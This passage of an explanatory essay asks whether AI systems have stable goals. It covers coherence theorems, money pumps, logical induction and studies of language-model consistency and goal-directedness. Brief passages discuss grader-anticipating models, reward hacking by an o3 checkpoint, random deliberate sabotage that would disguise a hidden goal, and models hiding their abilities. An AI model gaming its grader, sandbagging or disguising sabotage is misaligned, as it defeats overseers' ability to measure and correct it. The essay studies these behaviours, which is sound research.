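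Still, the prediction implies that a model's reward function is not enough to infer its goal. Two developers could use the same kind of grader and the same amount of computation, but get models with different goals because one of them used more environments. The free energy functional scores only the answers, so it would give both models the same score if their answers in training were the same.

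The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to vary the training. Moving the coin around teaches an agent that the right-hand end of the level is not what matters. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well wherever the developers put the coin, so, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalise it.

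## How should limited computation affect consistency?

Training is one reason to expect AI systems to have goals. Another is the *coherence argument*. Others can exploit an agent whose preferences conflict, so a capable agent should remove the conflicts, and it will then behave as if it were maximising expected utility. If this argument is right, inconsistency in a capable system is evidence that it has no stable goal. But consistency takes computation, so a limited agent may do better to remain somewhat inconsistent.

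### The money pump

In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It also prefers any fruit to nothing. Suppose that it starts with an apple and will pay a cent for any swap it likes:

1. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince.
2. It pays a cent to swap the quince for a pear.
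3. It pays a cent to swap the pear for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. A trader can repeat this *money pump* until the agent has no money left. Since money buys fruit, the agent loses something it wants.

### Do any theorems show this?

Writers on AI safety often cite theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, to support the coherence argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of these theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. The *complete class theorem* comes closer, showing that the policies that maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities are those that no other policy beats in some circumstances without doing worse in others. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

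Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may violate it. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a *preferential gap*.

A gap can also lead to a loss. An agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. This leaves it a dollar worse off, although neither swap went against its preferences. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent would then refuse the egg alone, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. Thornley argues that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against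 its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that money-pump arguments supply the missing axioms. He argued that an agent with circular preferences loses money, and that an agent with a gap in its preferences has no reason to object to a swap, so a trader can get it to accept whichever swap completes a cycle. He concluded that these arguments and the complete class theorem together make a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule does object to some swaps, and that ruling out circular preferences does not establish transitivity.

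Thornley seems to be right about completeness. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every sure loss, even under uncertainty, by comparing whole plans and applying a version of the rule. If no new options appear, the gaps stay the same no matter how many choices the agent makes.

However, these defences require foresight and memory, which a limited agent may lack. There are often far too many whole plans to compare. Thornley later became less sure that advanced AI systems would know what trades were coming, and accepted that without this knowledge, money pumps may give such systems a reason to have transitive preferences.

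Limited computation also naturally leaves gaps in an agent's preferences, because working out exactly how many dollars a wedding album is worth takes effort. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that when completeness is removed from a standard set of axioms, an agent's preferences can be represented by a set of expected utilities instead of just one. The agent prefers one option to another when every expected utility in the set is higher for that option. A group can have preferences of this kind too. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of a market of utility-maximising traders. The market as a whole does not maximise a utility function, but nobody can exploit it.

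The free energy functional cannot represent a preferential gap because it uses a single utility function. Adding a dollar to an option therefore always makes the agent at least slightly more likely to choose it.

### A pressure towards coherence

In her AI Impacts article, Katja Grace defends the weaker claim that agents with preferences face some pressure to become more coherent. Rohin Shah's observation that every behaviour maximises some utility function does not refute this, because the pressure depends on what the agent actually wants.

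Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so the user pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the program aims for its user to have both a good membership and more money, it is failing by its own standards, and it or its developers have a reason to change it, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence.

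An agent will fix an inconsistency in its preferences only if it notices the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make it a priority, wants to fix it and can change its preferences. Limited computation makes noticing harder and gives the agent more urgent things to think about. Grace thinks the pressure to become consistent probably makes agents more goal-directed, since an agent that works against itself wastes effort, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter. AI Impacts points out that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

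### Cycles caused by noise

The free energy model predicts how often a limited agent's choices should form a cycle. Suppose that three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent chooses separately within each pair, with a default that treats both options alike. It picks a over b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(a) − U(b)]))

There are two possible cycles. In one, the agent picks 2 over 1, 1 over 0 and 0 over 2. At β = 1, this cycle has a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The reverse cycle takes two small mistakes instead of one large one and has a probability of 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also about 6.4%. The total probability of a cycle is about 12.7%.

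| β | Picks 1 over 0, or 2 over 1 | Picks 2 over 0 | Chance of a cycle | Average offers to pump the agent once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 12.7% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.45% | 43 |

The last column assumes that a trader moves the agent from 2 to 1 to 0 and back to 2, repeating each offer until the agent accepts, and that the price of a swap is too small to affect the agent's choices. Noise therefore makes an agent exploitable, but the trader has to make many more offers as β rises.

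The agent in the middle row has a single, stable utility function. It also chooses as well as it can given how hard information is to get, so some inconsistency is optimal for it.

The prediction depends on the agent making each choice from scratch. If it ranked the options once and remembered the ranking, its choices would never form a cycle, even if the ranking were wrong. Memory can make an agent consistent with little computation, so consistent choices are not necessarily good ones.

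### Systematic inconsistency

Suppose an agent picks the apple over the pear, the pear over the quince and the quince over the apple, each 80% of the time. It produces this cycle in 51.2% of trials and the reverse cycle in only 0.8%. No utility function fits these choices at any fixed β. If β is positive, the agent picks the better option in each pair more often, so the apple would have to be better than the pear, the pear better than the quince and the quince better than the apple, which is impossible. A negative β reverses the ranking and leads to the same contradiction.

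The total rate of cycles is also higher than the formula allows. With a fixed β and the same default for every pair, cycles in the two directions are equally likely. If the agent picks the first option in a pair with probability p, the two cycles' probabilities multiply to the product of p(1 − p) over the three pairs, which is at most 1/64. Since the two probabilities are equal, each is at most 1/8 and their total is at most 25%.

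An observer can therefore separate noise from systematic inconsistency by having the agent repeat each choice many times. Giving the agent longer to think should also help separate them. If β doubles from 1 to 2, the chance of a cycle in the earlier example falls from 12.7% to 2.8%. But if extra thought doubled the log-odds of each choice between fruits, the 80% probabilities would rise to 94%, and the agent would produce a cycle 83% of the time.

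Preferences can be systematically inconsistent without forming a cycle. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble that gives $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89% and nothing otherwise. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first pair of options is the second pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each option, so no utility function over money explains both preferences.

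Another sign is a choice that changes with how the options are worded. Suppose an agent usually accepts a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive, and usually refuses it when told that 10% die. If its utilities depend only on who survives, a fixed β and a fixed default predict the same choice both times. A default that varies with the wording could explain the difference, but the observer would need independent evidence that the default varies this way.

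Limited computation can also cause systematic inconsistency. Suppose that an agent saves effort by choosing whichever of two laptops is better on more features, where 3 is the best score:

| Laptop | Speed | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The agent picks laptop B over A for battery life and price, C over B for speed and price, and A over C for speed and battery life. These choices form a cycle with no noise, although the agent may want the best laptop. Adding up the scores would show that all three are equally good. A systematic cycle therefore doesn't prove that a system has no goal, but it does show that a single β cannot describe the system's limitations.

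### The price of full coherence

Checking preferences among 1,000 options for cycles can require comparing 499,500 pairs. Beliefs are harder to check, because probabilities have to be consistent across every combination of truth values. Twenty yes-or-no statements have about a million combinations, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Many practical cases have shortcuts, but no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

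*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why full coherence is even more demanding when it covers mathematical statements. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A coherent agent can't consider a statement less likely than one that implies it, so it must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

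Such an agent has to know every mathematical truth it could prove. Otherwise, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can offer it a bet it is certain to lose. As with Savage's bettor, the calculations would usually cost more than the agent would lose on the bets. The same applies to preferences, since fixing an inconsistency that costs three cents a year is not worth an afternoon's thought.

### Logical induction

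A more realistic standard protects the agent only against opponents whose computation is also limited. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so an agent that considers the statement 70% likely must buy and sell shares at 70 cents. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders place orders based on the prices so far.

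A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses using every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the proof appears, then gains 50 cents every day.

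The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. The program combines the efficient traders into one, giving less weight to those later in its list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars. These gains total at most $1, so neither the combined trader nor any trader within it can exploit the market.

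A logical inductor learns to respect patterns that it cannot yet prove. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to give those three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, long before it could run the program. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. In the limit, its beliefs become fully coherent.

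A logical inductor's probabilities can still be terrible at any particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone set all of them to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every provable statement, how long a logical inductor will take to assign it a high probability. Their program uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on, so they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

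### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

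- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promised and actual rewards must grow without limit.

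This lets Savage's bettor bet sensibly on π without calculating its digits. Suppose each decision is between a certain reward x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends taking x and promises exactly x. It never falls short, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than ½. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis does better than it promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually approach ½ or more.

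Since the agent cannot keep overestimating, it must earn at least the larger of x and ½ on average. To do this, it must almost always take the bet when x is below ½ and the certain reward when x is above ½.

The same reasoning limits money pumps. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a given reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This guarantee covers only the average, so the agent can keep making losing trades forever if they become rare enough.

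Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computing such an agent takes only slightly longer than computing the hypotheses it considers. Their method is an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. This avoids a difficulty with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which requires the designer to find the best program for a machine. However, the agent only has to behave sensibly in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether a modified version of their conditions would guarantee coherence.

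No finite record of behaviour can violate either standard. An agent could go round the fruit cycle a million times and still be a boundedly rational inductive agent, as long as it eventually learned to stop. An evaluator with only a finite record needs a stricter standard, such as a maximum rate of cycles for a given amount of computation.

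## Are AI models more consistent when they have more compute?

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models are, but "consistent" can mean three things. A model may have stable preferences, so that its choices all fit one ranking of outcomes. It may give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Or it may work towards the same end throughout a task. "More compute" can also mean a larger model, a longer chain of reasoning that the model happens to write, or a larger reasoning budget, which the user sets.

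### Preferences between states of the world

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question asked the model to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

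They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for noise. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. The free energy model makes similar predictions for pairs, but it has one β for all outcomes, whereas here each outcome has its own amount of noise.

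Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also formed fewer preference cycles. In random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

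The low cycle rate is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because many of the 500 outcomes probably differ greatly in how much a model favours them, and even a noisy agent rarely forms a cycle when the differences are large. The more capable models were also trained differently, so the trend may not be due to size alone.

### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

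The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, the generator in one statement could range from poor to excellent. People and GPT-5.5 checked the resulting seven-step ladders, and 100 remained. Each model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement over one of the other statements as the ladder's statement improved. A curve passes if it never falls.

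When models directly compared two versions of the same statement, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. For example, a model might prefer the fifth version to the fourth in a direct comparison, yet choose the fourth more often when each was compared with other statements.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
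|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. Most of the evidence for this comes from GPT-5.4, since reasoning made little difference to two of the other models and made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse.

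Some of the gain may also come from flat curves, which the test counts as passes. A model that always chose the rival statement, however good the ladder's statement became, would pass every time. Always choosing the rival is sensible if it is much better, but it doesn't show that the model responds to the improvement. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a statistically clear trend fell from 86.1% to 76.8% for GPT-5.4-Nano and from 77.2% to 66.3% for the full GPT-5.4.

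On the other hand, a curve fails the test if it dips at all. If a model's true chance of choosing a statement rose from 50% to 60% between two versions, 20 independent trials of each would still show a fall about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer, so chance probably explains fewer of the dips than this suggests. For about 95% of ladders, a statement's position on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices, so the models did respond to quality. But their choices must also have depended on something else, perhaps each version's wording.

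The researchers argue that simple noise would affect all subjects equally, but models with reasoning on passed 89% of the time on life and species and only 39% on personal freedom. This is weak evidence because the first category contains only four ladders and the second only three. The difference could also come from noise, which would cause more dips in any category where the options are close in value.

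### How much of the error is inconsistent?

A model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this variation by repeatedly asking eight models about 119 positions. On average, a model's answers disagreed with each other 13% of the time and with other models' answers 22% of the time. The rate of disagreement within a single model ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

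Where a question has a correct answer, researchers can also ask whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, hoped that this would show whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent goal. They split a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in its average answer, and *variance* measures how far individual attempts depart from that average:

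error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the total variance divided by the total error across a set of questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are all occasional slips.

Suppose a model writes code that must pass a test, and it succeeds with probability p. Its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so for a single test, error-incoherence is simply the success rate:

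| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model can therefore make fewer errors and still score as more incoherent. The model in the last row fails a tenth as often as the model in the first row, but its failures are less predictable.

Over many tests, improvement can also lower the score. For example, a small model that passes each of 90 tests 80% of the time and always fails another 10 would average 28 failures, with an error-incoherence of 0.51. A larger model that passes each of the 90 tests 99% of the time but still fails the other 10 would average 10.9 failures, with an error-incoherence of only 0.08. The score falls when a model stops making occasional errors, and rises when it starts to pass some of the time on tests it used to always fail.

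For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence. If y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities that the model gives on one attempt, and f̄ is the geometric mean of these over all attempts, rescaled to sum to 1, then

E[−log f(correct answer)] = KL(y‖f̄) + E[KL(f̄‖f)]

The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. A version based on squared errors showed similar patterns.

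They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, 500 coding problems from SWE-bench, and questions about topics such as self-preservation. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. On the science questions, they let the frontier models assign a probability to each option, so that a response could reflect uncertainty without changing the answer.

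### Longer reasoning

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much reasoning the models wrote and found this pattern in every frontier model. In the coding tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. The models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, so the result is not just due to a higher success rate.

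The link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence could still be a side effect of difficulty. A model may reason longer about hard questions and guess at the answers, but get easy questions wrong only when it has a fixed misconception. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but similar accuracy.

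*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers seem plausible, while a long argument could support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if longer reasoning didn't make the model less stable. The split can't rule this out because the models chose how long to reason, so an experimenter would have to set the length to test it.

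Reasoning budgets come closer to doing that, and they had a different effect. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra budget may help models notice and correct mistakes. But the companies don't publish how the budgets work, and the change was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

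Averaging several attempts reduces inconsistency more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If both start at 0.25, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to about 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. This works for exam questions but not for an agent that sends an email or deletes a file, because the agent usually can't undo the action and try again.

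### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

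Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and wrote each step as a string of digits. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended nearer the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long sequence of steps. The networks always wrote the most likely digit, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from repeated attempts.

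Researchers and critics disagree about how to summarise these results. The abstract states that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM, a forum user, replies in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments, including on four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answers that two of the three main comparisons show a clear rise. But one of those two is the toy optimiser, and the other is a small survey in which some people ranked 60 entities, from AI models to companies, by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. For language models, the evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's weaker claim that greater capability does not consistently reduce error-incoherence.

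### Does inconsistent error mean there is no goal?

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with pursuit of the wrong goal and variance with the lack of a stable one. RobertM objects that bias can also come from lack of ability. The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment got stuck far from the minimum, but nobody would infer that they were aiming for a different point. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but it doesn't help an observer identify a goal. For example, a wasp that flies into every sugar trap has no variance in its behaviour, but this doesn't show whether it wants to be trapped or doesn't understand traps.

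High variance is also weak evidence that a model lacks a goal. Sohl-Dickstein argues that if a model were secretly pursuing its own ends, its errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers don't want. This holds only if the model's sabotage is consistent. A model that deliberately failed each coding test one time in ten, at random, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9.

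RobertM also points out that the measure ignores the size of the errors, so a nearly perfect model could score as extremely incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this but thinks such a model would still be safer than one with the same total error and more bias, because any unwanted aims would be less likely to persist across copies or over time. Another of the researchers agreed, in the discussion of RobertM's post, that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The researchers have since revised their blog post, and *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier version of its abstract had "incoherence".

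Hägele and colleagues believe that the tasks also leave out badly specified rewards, which are a major way a model could acquire the wrong goal. They expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The late o3 checkpoint may be an example, since its behaviour followed what it believed the grader wanted.

### Results from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on models from late 2026, but other studies have published repeated attempts. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models three times on 226 questions about satellite images. These counts allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence if answers are scored only as right or wrong. With three attempts, the usual estimate of the variance is 1/3 for each question with mixed results and 0 for the rest:

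| Model | Right every time | Mixed | Wrong every time | Average errors per attempt at the set | Estimated error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 25.3 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 | 29.7 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 85.7 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 44 | 53 | 129 | 155.7 | 0.11 |

Sonnet makes about a third as many errors as the smaller Haiku, but about the same share of them are inconsistent. Opus makes only slightly fewer errors than Sonnet, but repeats more of them. Qwen 3.7 Flash has the lowest error-incoherence of the four because it gets more than half of the questions wrong every time. The estimates are rough, but they show why repeatability and error-incoherence should be reported separately.

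*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. These five averaged 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if the model was right consistently. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions right only 89% of the time.

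Each of the top five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so their failures did not come from a complete lack of ability. Weaker models were much less reliable. The gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. These figures exaggerate how unreliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

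A model that answers single questions reliably may still lose track of a long task. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations, where they run experiments and then commit to an answer. Each stage of the longest investigations is no harder than in the medium ones, but earlier records drop out of the text available to the model. On one type of problem, a model labelled Flash succeeded every time at the easiest level, 96% of the time at the next and 6% at the longest. Stronger models do better on the benchmark as a whole. On 84 of its harder episodes, a model labelled Sol succeeded in 71 and Flash in 32, while a reference program succeeded in 79.

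### Can one β explain these results?

In the simplest resource-bounded account, a model has a fixed utility function and default, and more compute raises β. This account fits the preference results of Mazeika and colleagues fairly well, because a higher β makes choices more decisive and preference cycles rarer. It also explains why stronger models usually answer more reliably.

On this account, a bounded agent with the right goal should look more incoherent by the error-incoherence measure as it improves. Suppose that a model faces four possible answers, has a utility of 1 for the correct one and 0 for the others, and starts from a uniform default. At β = 1, it is right 48% of the time, and its error-incoherence, in the version based on squared errors, is 0.65. At β = 3, it is right 87% of the time and its error-incoherence is 0.91. As β rises further, errors become rarer, but error-incoherence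 approaches 1 because the model's only mistakes are random.

That matches the slight rise on the hardest questions, but not the results on easy ones, where larger models made fewer errors and had lower error-incoherence. Assuming that the model has the wrong goal doesn't explain the easy results, since a higher β would then make its errors more common. An observer has to assume that the model also has fixed mistakes, such as false beliefs about particular questions, which remain when the random slips disappear.

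A change in β also cannot explain why longer attempts at the same question were less consistent but about as accurate as shorter ones. In the four-answer example, accuracy determines β, and β determines error-incoherence, so two sets of attempts with equal accuracy should be equally incoherent. Averaging over many questions could hide opposite changes in accuracy, but β would then have to rise with reasoning length on some questions and fall on others.

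If utility rises with every step up a ladder, the model should choose each better version of a statement more often against any given rival, for any positive β. Noise can cause some dips in how often it does so, and a higher β would reduce them, which may be partly why reasoning helped GPT-5.4. But any dips that remain after enough independent trials require a default that depends on the wording, or a utility function that doesn't rise at every step.

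Even where more reasoning acts like a higher β, the size of the increase depends on the task. β would have to rise more for text than for pictures to fit Kelly and colleagues' results. No value of β can account for what happened to Flash in the longest investigations, because β describes how well a model uses the information available to it, not whether its earlier findings are still available.

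## How do behavioural tests of goals compare?

If no single β describes a model's limitations, an experimenter can measure the model's abilities directly, or change its situation and see how it responds. These tests don't start from a theory of the resources thinking uses.

### How much of its ability does a model use?

MEG gives the same score to an expert who is hardly trying and a beginner who is trying hard, as long as they perform equally well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tell them apart by first estimating how well each could do. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve the goal in its instructions:

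GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-effort score − random score)

All three scores are averages. The random score comes from choosing actions uniformly at random. The full-effort score is the highest any policy with the model's abilities could reach.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, and two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average. If the model could average 17 cm with full effort but averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm, and does, has a GD of 1, although its towers are shorter.

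Everitt and colleagues set four tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for one measurement and 0.3 cm for the average of nine.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
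|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose an arrangement and build it, despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
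| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

To estimate the full-effort score for information gathering, the researchers asked each model to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers. In each simulation, they added one of these errors to the true height of every block, picked the two that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's real height. They combined the errors from the other skills in a similar way.

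The eight models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest goal-directedness (GD) scores. Even these two seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on information gathering and the combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error. Most of the other models fell clearly short of 1 on at least some tasks.

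GD did not depend only on performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose it, so their GD was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the combined task, but about as many as expected from their separate skills, so their GD was high.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and built a poor tower without doing so. Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, since a builder only needs to know which blocks are tallest. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once, measured the two tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. But most models did not arrange the blocks optimally,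 so they were not just skipping unnecessary measurements.

Long conversations can also make models less accurate. To check for this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so conversation length does not explain most of the shortfall.

On the information-gathering task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Encouragement teaches no new skill, so the improvement is good evidence that the model had not been using its full ability. Even with encouragement, it remained far below its full-effort score.

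### What the measure assumes

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something stable about them. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether models would rebuild a 15-block tower after it fell. Still, every task involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across many domains.

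The full-effort score depends on accurate estimates of the separate skills. If a model makes little effort on the subtasks, it will seem less able than it is, which raises its GD. The researchers assume that short tasks require less motivation than long ones. This is plausible for a model that gets careless, but not for one that deliberately hides its abilities. It is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs, because the scores alone can't distinguish weak skills from weak effort.

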